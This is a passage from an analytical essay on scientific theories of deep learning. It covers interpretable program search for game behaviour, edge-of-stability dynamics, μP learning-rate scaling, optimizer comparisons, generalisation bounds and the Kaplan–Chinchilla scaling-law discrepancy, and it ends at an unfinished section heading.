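NeuNeu predicts well, but nobody can read 19.5 million weights as a theory. Hu and colleagues suggest studying which patterns it relies on, in the hope of finding better formulas. Other researchers have made the machine write a readable description directly.

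Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, did this for repeated games of rock-paper-scissors. They had 129,087 choices made by 411 people against 15 simple computer opponents, and they collected 90,000 choices from each of four language models under matching conditions. A perfectly rational player would choose at random to avoid being predictable, but each opponent had a pattern that an attentive player could exploit.

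They then used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites short programs to raise their score. Each program predicted a player's next move. Its score depended on how well it predicted games it had not been fitted to, and on how easy its code was to understand, by a standard measure from software engineering. The winning programs beat a hand-built model from behavioural game theory on all five data sets, and did at least about as well as a recurrent neural network, a flexible predictor that is hard to read.

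For each kind of player, Wang and colleagues then looked at the simplest program that predicted nearly as well as the best one. The program for people counts how often the opponent has played each move. The programs for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro count which move tends to follow which, and the one for GPT 5.1 keeps an even larger table. This difference would explain why the three models won more often than people did. Wang and colleagues present the programs only as hypotheses about how the players decide.

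This result supports simple descriptions but, if anything, weakens the case for having people write them. A short program found by a machine predicted the behaviour of large language models well, at least in one small game. But people had chosen the game, the measure of readability and the rule for picking the final program. The language model used in the search could also draw on theories of strategic behaviour from its training text, so human theorising contributed to the search too.

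Human knowledge may have a more lasting place in this kind of search than in chess. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, observe that automated searches often favour accurate prediction over plausible structure. Their system, DisCo, rejects models with an invalid structure and removes redundant parameters, whose values could not be determined from the data. On three behavioural tasks, it did about as well as models designed for each task. Models found without the structural check tended to break known constraints on behaviour and matched outside measures of cognition less consistently. In chess the only aim is to win, so there is no reason to keep a constraint that loses games. But a scientist who wants to know why people behave as they do may accept slightly worse predictions from a model that makes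 sense.

### Whether AI will understand itself first

Simon and colleagues give three replies to the objection that if machines get better at finding descriptions, people might as well wait for them. They say that theory is already useful and will become more so, so the work should bring benefits soon. They also think it unlikely that an AI working alone will suddenly solve the theory of deep learning. They expect breakthroughs to come from human scientists who use AI or work with it, at least for a transitional period. Finally, they argue that safety will require some human oversight unless people completely trust AI systems to police themselves, and that overseers will do their job better if they have a theory they can follow.

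The forecast about human scientists is the weakest part, because it describes a transitional period of unknown length, and in the rock-paper-scissors study a machine already wrote the hypotheses while people set the problem. The argument from usefulness is safer, since it requires only that the theory be useful before better theorists arrive. The argument from oversight would hold even if machines made all the discoveries, because it depends on who can understand the theory, not who wrote it. A program of the kind AlphaEvolve found could meet the need for a theory people can understand, but NeuNeu could not, however accurate its forecasts became, until somebody worked out what its weights had captured.

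## What theories of trained networks predict, and what happens when builders use them

Simon and colleagues want human overseers to be able to follow a theory called learning mechanics, which so far exists only in pieces. Their paper groups the pieces into five lines of evidence that a fuller theory is coming.

Two of the lines come from mathematical work on simplified networks, some of which theorists can solve exactly. If they leave out the nonlinear steps between layers, for example, the whole network can only multiply its input by a matrix, yet its layers still affect each other during training. Such a network learns the strongest correlations in its data first, and ordinary networks also tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. Theorists also study networks as their width, the number of units in each layer, goes to infinity. Physicists derive the ideal gas law similarly,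 by assuming infinitely many particles, and it still describes a real container of gas accurately.

Two more lines come from measurement: simple empirical formulas, such as scaling laws, and similarities between networks trained in different ways. The last line is a set of rules for choosing hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training starts, such as the learning rate.

These theories are far from complete. They can accurately predict the test error of one class of simplified networks, but these networks never change their internal features as real ones do, so the predictions often overestimate how much data a real network needs. No one can yet reliably predict the exponent of a scaling law before measuring it.

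The five lines all concern training, and they mostly deal with aggregate quantities such as the average loss. Simon and colleagues compare training to motion, with gradients pushing the weights through a space of possible settings as forces push an object. Like physicists, they prefer accurate predictions of the typical case to guarantees about the worst one.

They also follow physics, where students learn a law together with its limits, in requiring the theory to state its limits. They apply this standard to the discretization hypothesis, their name for an assumption behind much of the work on infinite networks. The hypothesis is that a real network roughly approximates an infinitely large one, so finite size saves computation, memory and data but generally worsens performance. Finding a general benefit of finite size that no other method could provide would refute it.

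### Why an aggregate law can be simple

Simon and colleagues agree with Sutton that what a network learns is hard to write down. Their example is a mathematical function that tells dogs from cats given only the pixel values, and they say people invented deep learning because writing one is so difficult. They don't expect learning mechanics to supply such functions. They leave questions of meaning mainly to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the features and algorithms inside a trained network. They describe that field as still largely qualitative.

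A network that classifies images can obey a simple law even though its contents are complicated. Simon and colleagues report a 2020 finding by Papyan and others that, by the end of training, the network's last internal layer represents all the examples of a class by nearly the same point, and the points for different classes are equally far apart. The points for three classes form an equilateral triangle, and those for four form a regular tetrahedron. The triangle is the same whether the classes are cats, dogs and horses or three kinds of tumour. It shows how the classes are arranged, but not which features, such as ears or edges, the network used to tell them apart.

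Averaging explains part of this simplicity. Listing the results of 10,000 fair coin tosses requires recording every one, but the share of heads will almost certainly be between 48% and 52%. The loss is likewise averaged over many examples. But weights are not independent, as coin tosses are, and Simon and colleagues warn that most aggregate statistics of a network follow no simple law that anyone has found. An aggregate quantity can also be simple because some feedback holds it at a fixed value, as happens at the edge of stability, which is probably the best-understood regularity in how networks train.

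### The edge of stability

Suppose a single weight is a distance $x$ from its best value, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$. The constant $k$ is the curvature, which measures how quickly the slope changes as the weight moves. The gradient is $kx$, so a step of gradient descent gives

$$x^{(t+1)} = (1-\eta k)\,x^{(t)}.$$

The distance shrinks if $1-\eta k$ lies between −1 and 1, and grows without limit if $k$ is greater than $2/\eta$. The one-weight network described earlier had a curvature of 8, so its learning rate limit was 2/8, or 0.25. With a learning rate of 0.1, the largest safe curvature is 20. The table shows a weight that starts at a distance of 1.

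| Step | Distance when $k=15$ | Distance when $k=25$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | −0.125 | −3.375 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 57.7 |

The weight jumps over its best value at every step in both columns. At a curvature of 15 it lands closer to that value each time, and at 25 it lands further away.

The loss of a large network has a different curvature in each direction in which the weights can move, and theorists call the largest of these curvatures the sharpness. Experiments published in 2021 showed that the sharpness does not stay below $2/\eta$ throughout training, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, although that would be the natural explanation of why gradient descent works. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical run, in which a transformer was trained to recognise images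 with a learning rate of 0.01. The sharpness rose until it reached the threshold, here 200, at around step 2,900. The weights then began to swing back and forth in the sharpest direction, further each time, and the loss went up.

So far this matches what one would expect from the table, but the weights didn't diverge. The sharpness suddenly fell below 200 and the swings died down. For the rest of training the sharpness stayed close to the threshold, while the loss fluctuated from step to step but fell in the long run. Simon and colleagues show the same pattern in three architectures trained at several learning rates, with the sharpness climbing to about $2/\eta$ and staying there in each case.

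The table can't explain the fall in sharpness, because its loss has the same curvature everywhere. Damian and others found the explanation by taking the approximation of the loss one order further, to terms in the third power of the displacement. Let $\bar w$ be the point around which the weights swing, $u$ the sharpest direction, $x$ the present displacement in that direction and $S$ the sharpness. The gradient at the displaced point is then approximately

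$$\nabla \mathcal{L}(\bar w + xu) \approx \nabla \mathcal{L}(\bar w) + xS\,u + \tfrac{1}{2}x^2\,\nabla S.$$

The term $xSu$ causes the swings, and it changes sign when the weights cross to the other side. The last term contains $x^2$, so its sign stays the same. Because gradient descent moves against the gradient, this term makes every step reduce the sharpness a little as well as the loss. The effect is negligible while the swings are small and becomes strong as they grow, until the sharpness drops below the threshold and the swings shrink again.

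An invented loss with two weights shows the balance. Let $\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2 - 2k$, where $k$ is now a weight too, so training can change the curvature. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies $x$ by $1-0.1k$, as before, and adds $0.2 - 0.05x^2$ to $k$. While $x$ is close to zero, the curvature rises by about 0.2 a step. Once the curvature passes 20, $x$ starts to grow in size, and by the time $x$ is 4 or −4 the curvature is falling by 0.6 a step. The curvature stays constant when $x$ is 2 or −2.

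Real networks are harder to follow in this detail. Several directions often reach the threshold together, and their swings affect each other in complex and often chaotic ways. Cohen and colleagues avoided the problem by describing only the average path. The average of $x$ is zero, so the term that causes the swings drops out, but the average of $x^2$, which they call $\sigma^2$, does not. When only one direction is at the threshold, the averaged path, or central flow, is

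$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla \mathcal{L} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\nabla S\right], \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{2\,\langle \nabla S, -\nabla \mathcal{L}\rangle}{\lVert \nabla S\rVert^2}.$$

They found $\sigma^2$ by working out how large the swings must be to keep the sharpness at exactly $2/\eta$. The bracket in the numerator measures how fast the sharpness would rise without the swings. In the invented example, the formula gives $\sigma^2 = 4$, so $x$ is again 2 or −2.

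On the image-recognition transformer, Cohen and colleagues found that the formula accurately predicted the size of the swings and that the central flow stayed close to the actual path of the weights. The path computed without the swings drifted steadily away from the actual one. They also derived a version for any number of directions, and central flows for RMSProp, an update rule that adapts its step size during training. Along the central flow for gradient descent the loss only falls, so a researcher can use it to measure progress that the swings would otherwise hide.

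The theory's derivation is informal, and it covers only training that uses the whole data set at every step, whereas builders of large models use a small random batch each time. The theory also doesn't explain why the sharpness rises, which nobody has explained for realistic networks. Because the formula contains the gradient of the loss, a researcher still needs the network and its data to compute the path.

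Within those limits, doubling the learning rate halves the sharpness that training can sustain, so the rate affects where the weights end up as well as how fast they get there. The threshold $2/\eta$ depends only on the learning rate, so a researcher can use it without knowing what the network has learned.

### What critics doubt

Critics of learning mechanics mostly accept results like this one but doubt their importance, because theorists usually explain things that experimenters have already seen. The edge of stability partly fits this complaint. Experimenters saw the plateau before anyone could explain it, and Cohen and colleagues assumed it to derive $\sigma^2$. But their derivation also predicted the size of the swings and the path of the weights, neither of which they had assumed, and both predictions matched measurements.

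The complaint that the theory has little practical use is harder to answer. Simon and colleagues themselves write that theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning. The few exceptions they list include scaling laws, rules for setting learning rates, methods for tracing a model's output to its training examples, and several new update rules. They compare these to local theories, which help with one part of the work without explaining the whole model. A critic can reply that engineers could have found the learning-rate rules by experiment, or with a short calculation on a toy network.

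Critics also object that learning mechanics doesn't reveal which algorithm a particular network has learned. For example, knowing the sharpness of a bank's model wouldn't help someone audit it for unfair lending. Simon and colleagues concede this. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology and the study of a model's behaviour to psychology, and they think all three are needed. That is reasonable, but their title, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, sounds more ambitious than the programme.

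Theories of training are now quite sophisticated but still offer little to the builders of the largest models. One response is that the important complexity may lie in the data, so theorists should study that. The no-free-lunch theorem supports this view. It implies that no learner can generalise well on completely arbitrary data, so a model that does well on new tasks must be exploiting some structure they share with its training data. Most people would guess that practice in French helps more with Italian than with chess, but there is no theory of data from which to derive this.

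The learner still matters under the theorem. A lookup table could store every sentence a language model was trained on and still have no entry for a new one. Structure in the data helps only a learner that tends to find it. Simon and colleagues therefore want theories of both the structure in data and how networks learn it, and they count both as part of learning mechanics.

### A test for theories in use

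A theory that describes trained networks can limit a system only if someone uses the theory to build it. When an engineer sets a learning rate with a formula from learning mechanics, the formula becomes part of the design. Strictly speaking, it isn't the kind of built-in knowledge Sutton criticized, because it concerns training rather than a domain such as chess or speech. But his deeper complaint about chess features was that they stopped helping as computation grew, and the same could happen with a rule about training.

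A more useful question is whether the theory's advantage holds or shrinks as computation grows. One natural measure of that advantage is how many times as much computation a system without the theory would need to reach the same error.

The two invented programs from the discussion of built-in knowledge illustrate failure, because the hand-built program's advantage shrinks as computation grows. With one unit of computation, the hand-built program has an error of 0.50, and the general program would need 16 units to match it, so the advantage is a factor of 16. The factor falls to about 3.6 at 100 units and about 0.06 at 10,000, where the general program could match the hand-built one with 6% of the computation. If a theory improves learning itself, its factor should stay level or rise.

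The test evaluates a design choice, and the theory behind the choice can be true even if the choice's advantage disappears. The choice also provides more information than a label does. The interpretability company Goodfire, for instance, wants to use knowledge of a model's internal features to control what it learns from each training example. In an example from Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a model trained on arithmetic written in the style of a pirate learns both to do arithmetic and to talk like a pirate. Researchers could split each update into parts, label the parts by what they affect, and keep only the parts that affect arithmetic.

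Goodfire denies that this is built-in knowledge, arguing that the method hard-wires no preconceptions and puts more computation into the general process of training. But someone still has to decide that the pirate talk should go. The company also reports that deleting the pirate direction from each update eventually fails because the model learns the style in some other way, and says its methods must avoid working against training like this. It expects a dramatically better return on computation as a result. Goodfire sells this kind of work, so the claim needs an independent test comparing models of several sizes trained with and without the method.

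### Learning rates for wide networks

Maximal update parameterisation (μP) is the clearest case of learning mechanics in practical use. Engineers find a good learning rate by training a model many times with different rates. They can't afford to do this with a very large model, and the best rate for a narrow model is usually wrong for a wide one.

The reason is that each unit adds up signals from all the units in the previous layer. Adam, the update rule that most builders of language models use in some form, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$, whether its gradient is large or small. If the previous layer has $n$ units, $n$ weights move at once. Their effects mostly add up because they all respond to the same error, so the unit's total changes by about $\eta n$.

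Suppose the signals have size 1 and the learning rate is 0.0032. In a layer of width 128, one step changes the total by about 0.41. In a layer of width 4,096, the same learning rate changes it by about 13, which is far too much. To keep the change the same, the engineer has to reduce the rate in proportion to the width:

$$\eta(n) = \eta_{\text{base}} \cdot \frac{n_{\text{base}}}{n}.$$

Increasing the width from 128 to 4,096 multiplies it by 32, so the rate falls to 0.0001, and the total again changes by about 0.41. This formula is for Adam, and other update rules need different powers of the width. A layer keeps its old rate if its number of inputs doesn't grow.

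A more general result lies behind this sketch. Yang and Hu asked in 2021 which powers of the width would allow useful training in an infinitely wide network. According to Simon and colleagues, Yang and Hu found that whenever training neither diverges nor has no effect, the network's internal features either stay frozen or keep changing as it trains. μP is the choice that keeps them changing, and it is named for letting each layer change as much as it can without diverging.

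Yang and others tested the idea in 2022 on transformers of different widths. When they left the learning rate unscaled, the best rate fell as the models got wider. With μP, the best rate stayed nearly the same, so they could tune a narrow model, which takes less compute, and use its settings for a wide one.

Later tests of μP are favourable, but their results are less clear-cut. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tuned the learning rate at a width of 128 and used it for transformers of widths up to 4,096, with several update rules. μP consistently gave a lower loss than an unscaled rate. But the best rate still drifted with width for some of the update rules, and for one of them, SOAP, μP failed to keep the size of the changes constant across widths even at the start of training.

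Qiu and colleagues trace these failures to the assumption that width grows without limit while the number of training steps and the number of examples in each step stay fixed. But a language model only a few thousand units wide may process millions of tokens in a single step. They largely fixed the problem in two ways, by applying the update rule to blocks of fixed size and by setting the size of each update directly. They also cite larger experiments by Everett and others, in which μP set Adam's learning rate considerably too high. They suggest that anyone who increases the width more than tenfold may need to add a measured correction to μP.

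By the proposed test, μP does well against an unscaled learning rate, because the mistake of leaving the rate alone gets worse as models get wider. But that is a weak opponent. A stronger one is a formula that engineers fit to experiments without any theory. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, did this for the hyperparameters that need to change with scale. They searched for the best settings in 12 combinations of model size and amount of data, with models of up to about 520 million weights, and fitted

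$$h(N,D) = \alpha N^{-A}D^{-B} + \beta,$$

where $h$ is the best value of a hyperparameter, $N$ the size of the model and $D$ the amount of data. For a model of 1.2 billion weights trained with AdamW, a common version of Adam, the fitted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best that a full search could find.

The critics are right that engineers can do without the theory here if they can pay for a great many training runs. μP gives them the exponent without those runs, though they may have to correct it. Its stated limits are also useful, because engineers know to check the infinite-width assumption when the rule fails.

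### Positional encodings

Christopher Potts, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford, denies that improvements from studying a model's insides have to be highly customised. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he answers people who cite the bitter lesson against interpretability. As he describes their argument, any such improvement will be highly customised, and scaling up a simple system will eventually beat it.

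His example is how transformers track word order. The core operation of a transformer compares tokens without regard to their order, so designers add a positional encoding, a signal that marks where each token stands. Early designs used absolute positions, with a different signal for each position. A model trained on texts of 2,000 tokens has therefore not been trained on position 5,000. Many later designs use the distance between two tokens instead, so a noun and the adjective just before it are related in the same way on page 1 and on page 50.

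Potts says that researchers found the better encodings by carefully studying transformers and what the models had learned, and that these encodings helped make today's very long inputs possible. He argues that scaling up absolute encodings would not have been enough. If he is right, this advantage grows with scale, at least when scale means text length.

Potts offers no measurements, however, and he counts a lot of work as interpretability "in a broad sense". Some of the credit may belong to ordinary trial and error. He also claims that this kind of work uses no human priors, which seems too strong. The idea that distance matters more than absolute position is an assumption about language, much as convolution contains an assumption about pictures. It is very general, and it gets more useful as texts get longer. His argument would be safer if he said that some human knowledge remains useful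 as models scale, and that studying models is one way to find out which.

### Faster update rules

Several recent update rules also owe something to theory, and the evidence on whether their advantage lasts is in dispute. AdamW adjusts each weight separately. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo treat the weights of a layer as a single matrix and take account of how they work together. Muon is the simplest to describe. It splits the gradient matrix $G$ into directions and strengths, $G = U\Sigma V^\top$, and then discards the strengths in $\Sigma$, so that the update is

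$$\Delta W = -\eta\,UV^\top.$$

If the gradient has a strength of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, plain gradient descent moves the weights a hundred times as far in the first direction as in the second, while Muon moves them equally far in both. Muon's update is the steepest descent step under a limit on how much the update can stretch any input.

Developers of such rules have often claimed that their rules train models up to twice as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues suspected that much of this speedup came from comparing a carefully tuned new rule with a badly tuned AdamW. They showed that changing only the learning rate in a popular recipe could make AdamW twice as fast on a small model. They then compared AdamW with ten other rules, tuning each one's hyperparameters separately.

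Matrix-based rules were still the fastest, but by less than their developers had claimed. Their advantage shrank as models grew, from about 1.4 times at 0.1 billion weights to only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. Wen and colleagues measured speed by the number of training tokens needed to reach a given loss, which leaves out the extra computation these rules need in each step. They put that extra computation at up to 10%, which could cancel the gain at 1.2 billion weights. They also predicted, from a formula fitted to 16 runs, that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights. This loss of advantage with scale looks much like the decline of the hand-built program.

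Qiu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion three months later. They trained models of similar design, from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights, and found that Muon, SOAP and Shampoo kept an advantage of about 1.4 times at every size. They had tuned each rule only on the smallest model. For the larger models, they scaled the learning rate by μP and made the weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, inversely proportional to the model's width. When they left both settings unscaled, the advantage quickly vanished. When they scaled Muon by a recipe that works well for AdamW, its advantage fell below 1.1 times for the largest model.

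Tuning can matter this much because loss falls slowly with computation. If loss falls as the 0.05 power of computation, as Kaplan and colleagues found, an update rule that reduces the computation needed by a factor of 1.4 lowers the loss by only about 1.7% for the same computation. A slightly wrong learning rate can easily raise the loss by that much. Qiu and colleagues calculate that a 2% change in loss corresponds to a change of about 40% in computation.

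There is some reason to prefer Qiu and colleagues' result to Wen and colleagues'. Wen and colleagues tuned every rule thoroughly on smaller models, but at 1.2 billion weights they used fitted settings, which they checked with a full search only for AdamW. If the fitted settings for Muon were slightly off, Muon's advantage would have seemed to shrink. Qiu and colleagues doubled and halved the learning rate and weight decay of all four rules on larger models and found no improvement.

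Qiu and colleagues also used smaller batches than Wen and colleagues, and a fixed 20 training tokens per weight, while Wen and colleagues went up to about 160, and to about 320 for some of their smaller models. Wen and colleagues found that the advantage of matrix-based rules grew with the amount of data but shrank with model size. The effect of extra computation on this advantage may therefore depend on whether builders use it to train larger models or to train on more data.

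Neither group trained anything larger than 1.4 billion weights. The developers of Kimi K2, a language model with about a trillion weights, used a variant of Muon, so some builders evidently expect the advantage to last. But one successful model can't show that it did without a matching model trained with AdamW. The prediction for 7 billion weights is easier to check, by training one model with Muon and one with AdamW on about 140 billion tokens each, with enough tuning at that size to make sure that neither has the wrong learning rate.

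## What becomes of a theory when data and scale change

Even a theory that helps builders today may not help them for long, because they keep changing what they build. The full obsolescence argument has four premises.

1. A descriptive theory makes correct predictions only for the kinds of data, architecture and training method that its proposers assumed or tested.
2. Builders keep replacing all of these, and theorists can't foresee the replacements.
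3. After a replacement, the theory's predictions are false, or no longer concern anything that people build.
4. A theory in that state is worth little.

It follows that work on theories of present systems will soon be worth little. Simon and colleagues do not answer this argument. Their section on scepticism addresses five objections, including that decades of work have produced no theory and that existing theories cover only primitive networks, but none is about changing methods.

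The third premise is the doubtful one because it treats all changes alike. In the one-weight network, each step multiplies the distance from the right answer by $1-8\eta$. This law still holds when the desired output changes. When the input changes, the law keeps its form but the constant 8 changes. If the loss is no longer a squared error, the curvature may vary with the weight, and then the form itself is wrong because no constant makes the law true.

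When a change in data or scale alters a constant in a theory, researchers have to measure it again, but they still know what to measure. They have nothing to reuse only when the form of the theory fails.

### Bounds that depend on the model class

The classical mathematics of learning from examples is a clear case of a theory whose form failed. It concerns when a model that does well on its training examples will also do well on new ones. The difference between the two error rates is the generalisation gap. Classical explanations of a small gap relied on the richness of the model class, the set of all functions the model could compute with some setting of its weights. A model that can fit anything will fit its training examples whether or not it has found a real pattern, so its success on them is weak evidence that it has found one.

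In the simplest version, the class contains $H$ functions and there are $n$ training examples. With 95% probability, every function in the class then satisfies

$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(40H)}{2n}}.$$

For a thousand functions and 50,000 examples, the gap is at most about 1 percentage point. But a network with 1.65 million weights of 32 bits each has about 53 million bits, so $H$ can be as large as 2 to the power of 53 million. The formula then limits the gap to about 1,900 percentage points, which is correct but uninformative because no gap can exceed 100.

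One could still hope that the class of functions a network effectively uses is much smaller, perhaps because of its architecture or because of regularisation, a name for measures that discourage a network from fitting accidents of its training data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, put this hope to a simple test. They took standard image-recognition networks and trained them on CIFAR10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, after replacing every label with a random one. A picture of a frog might now carry the label "truck", so there was nothing to learn. These are their results for a network called Inception, with 1,649,402 weights and no regularisation:

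| Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

The network memorised every random label in its training set, where guessing would get about 10% right. It used the same training settings as with the true labels and took only modestly longer to train. On ImageNet, with about a million pictures in 1,000 classes, a larger network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels. Networks could even memorise labels for pictures of pure noise.

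A bound that depends only on the model class and the number of examples must be the same for both rows of the table, because the rows differ only in their labels. With random labels the gap is about 90 points, so the bound must be at least 90 and can't explain why the gap with true labels is only about 14. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) makes the same point by noting that if the effective class had been simple, the networks would have failed to fit random labels and their training error would have been high.

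More refined measures of richness fail too. Rademacher complexity measures how closely, on average, the best function in a class can match random labels on the given examples. At its maximum of 1, it gives no useful bound. The experiment measures this almost directly, and Zhang and colleagues expect a value near 1 for many networks. Uniform stability, which measures how much the result of training depends on any single example, doesn't depend on the labels, so it can't separate the two rows either. Regularisation explains little of the difference, since the best test accuracy was about 89% with it and 85.75% without it. However, one older network, AlexNet, did fail to fit random labels when regularised.

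This is the best case I know of for the obsolescence argument.

Explanations that worked for small models stopped working once networks had more weights than examples. Inception had about 33 weights for each CIFAR10 picture. The theorem is still true, but anyone who put a large network's numbers into it could see that it had become uninformative. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network needs only $2n+d$ weights to fit any labels on $n$ examples of $d$ numbers each. For CIFAR10 that is about 103,000 weights, a sixteenth of Inception's total.

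Since only the labels differed, a better explanation has to mention the data as well as the network, and probably the training method too. Zhang and colleagues point out that in linear models, gradient descent settles on a solution with small weights even when many others fit the examples equally well. This is some evidence against Sutton's claim to Patel that nothing in gradient descent favours solutions that generalise. But small weights don't guarantee good generalisation, and the result doesn't explain why some architectures generalise better than others.

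### How large a model to train

Scaling laws have had a milder history. A builder with a fixed amount of computation has to choose between a larger model and more training data. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens. Doubling the model halves the data that the builder can afford.

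Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as $C^{0.73}$, which leaves $C^{0.27}$ for the data. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put both exponents close to 0.5. The two laws give very different advice to someone with 100 times more computation:

| Law | Weights | Tokens | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
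| Kaplan and colleagues | 29 times as many | 3.5 times as many | about an eighth as many |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 10 times as many | 10 times as many | unchanged |

The earlier law influenced the size of several large models. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per weight, and Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on the same amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their own law by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, with the same amount of computation. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per weight. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests and took less computation to run.

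One of their three methods was to fit a formula for the loss:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$E$ is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The other terms are the added loss from having a finite model and finite data. At the best allocation, moving a little computation from data to size lowers one term as much as it raises the other, so $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$. Substituting $D = C/6N$ shows that the best $N$ grows as $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, the exponent is 0.5.

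Hoffmann and colleagues fitted constants that gave an exponent of 0.46, slightly below the 0.50 and 0.49 from their other methods, and a best size of 40 billion weights for Gopher's compute budget. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of their data and refitted the formula. The new constants give an exponent of 0.51 and a best size of about 72 billion weights, very close to Chinchilla's size.

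### Why the measurements differed

Both groups trained transformers to predict the next token, so the gap between their exponents, 0.73 and 0.5, needed explaining. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered the learning rate over about 130 billion tokens in every run, so a model they assessed early in a run had hardly begun to benefit from the lower rate.

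In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues checked this by reproducing the older result and then correcting the procedure one step at a time. They analysed over 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million weights, on two collections of web text. They started from the older paper's raw exponent of 0.88, which Kaplan and colleagues had reduced to 0.73 by adjusting for batch size, the number of tokens in each training step.

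| Procedure | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| As in the 2020 paper | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Also count the last layer's computation | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Also match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Drop the decay, but tune batch size and other settings | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The last layer turns a transformer's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out of the count underestimates the computation by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest, which distorts the trend. Kaplan and colleagues also gave every model a warm-up, an initial period in which the learning rate rises gradually, of 1.6 billion tokens. Small models had to train for longer than was efficient to finish it. Small compute budgets therefore seemed to require a lot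 of data, and the amount required seemed to grow slowly as budgets increased. The fixed batch size of half a million tokens caused a similar problem, because it left the smallest models with only a few hundred training steps.

The learning rate decay, which was the suspected cause, had little effect. Matching it to each run moved the exponent by only about 0.03, and Porian and colleagues got their final value of about 0.5 with a constant learning rate.

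In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. They assumed the newer law was correct and worked out what the older study would then have measured. Kaplan and colleagues did not count the embedding weights, a table with a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Pearce and Song estimate that a model with 1 million other weights has about 4.7 million embedding weights, while a model with 1 billion other weights has only about 47 million. The omission therefore matters mainly for small models.

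Pearce and Song simulated models of the sizes in the older study, leaving out the embedding weights, and got an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which constants they used for the newer law. They also trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted all the weights and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. If embeddings are left out, as in the older study, the best model size does not follow a power law, and the straight line fitted in 2020 approximated one stretch of a curve.

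Porian and colleagues object that this analysis leaves out the warm-up problem and so explains 0.73 but not the raw 0.88. Their experiments also used about a thousand times more computation. Both groups still agree that the main cause is what the older study left out of its count.

### Obsolescence or a corrected measurement

The change from 0.73 to 0.5 corrected a measurement error. Porian and colleagues got about 0.5 at roughly the scale of the 2020 study and on similar text, so the older exponent was wrong even for the kind of model it came from. The error still led builders to train oversized models, but better measurements could have prevented it without any knowledge of future systems.

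Larger experiments would also have made this law easier to measure correctly. Porian and colleagues note that the last layer becomes negligible in large models, that a fixed warm-up eventually becomes short enough, and that large models are less sensitive to their settings.

Kaplan and colleagues estimated where their laws must break down. They expected efficient training to use data that grew only as about $C^{0.26}$. With so little data, the loss could fall no faster than $C^{-0.03}$, but another of their laws had it falling as $C^{-0.05}$. The two predictions begin to conflict at around 10,000 petaflop-days, where one petaflop-day is a day's work at $10^{15}$ operations a second. Kaplan and colleagues warned that this estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. Gopher's budget of about 6,700 petaflop-days was near the estimate, but the laws were already recommending the wrong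 model size at far smaller budgets. In a direct comparison at about 12 petaflop-days, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the model size from their own law had a clear advantage.

The form of one law did change. The 2020 formula for loss against computation described small models fairly well but was a poor guide to large ones. It has no $E$, so it leaves out the levelling-off that its proposers expected but did not see in their data. With $E$ included, the rest of the loss falls as a power of computation, with an exponent of roughly 0.16 to 0.18. Pearce and Song showed that fitting the formula without $E$ to simulated small models gives an exponent of about 0.07, not far from the 0.057 that they quote from the older study.

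Builders have since moved away from 20 tokens per weight as well, for a different reason. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget, and that builders deliberately train some small models on far more text because small models take less computation to run. Builders can use the same formula to estimate how much loss this choice adds. With the refitted constants and Gopher's budget, the best model has 72 billion weights and a loss of 1.97. A model with 18 billion weights and four times as much data has a loss of 1.99 and needs about a quarter of the computation to produce each token.

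### When fresh data run out

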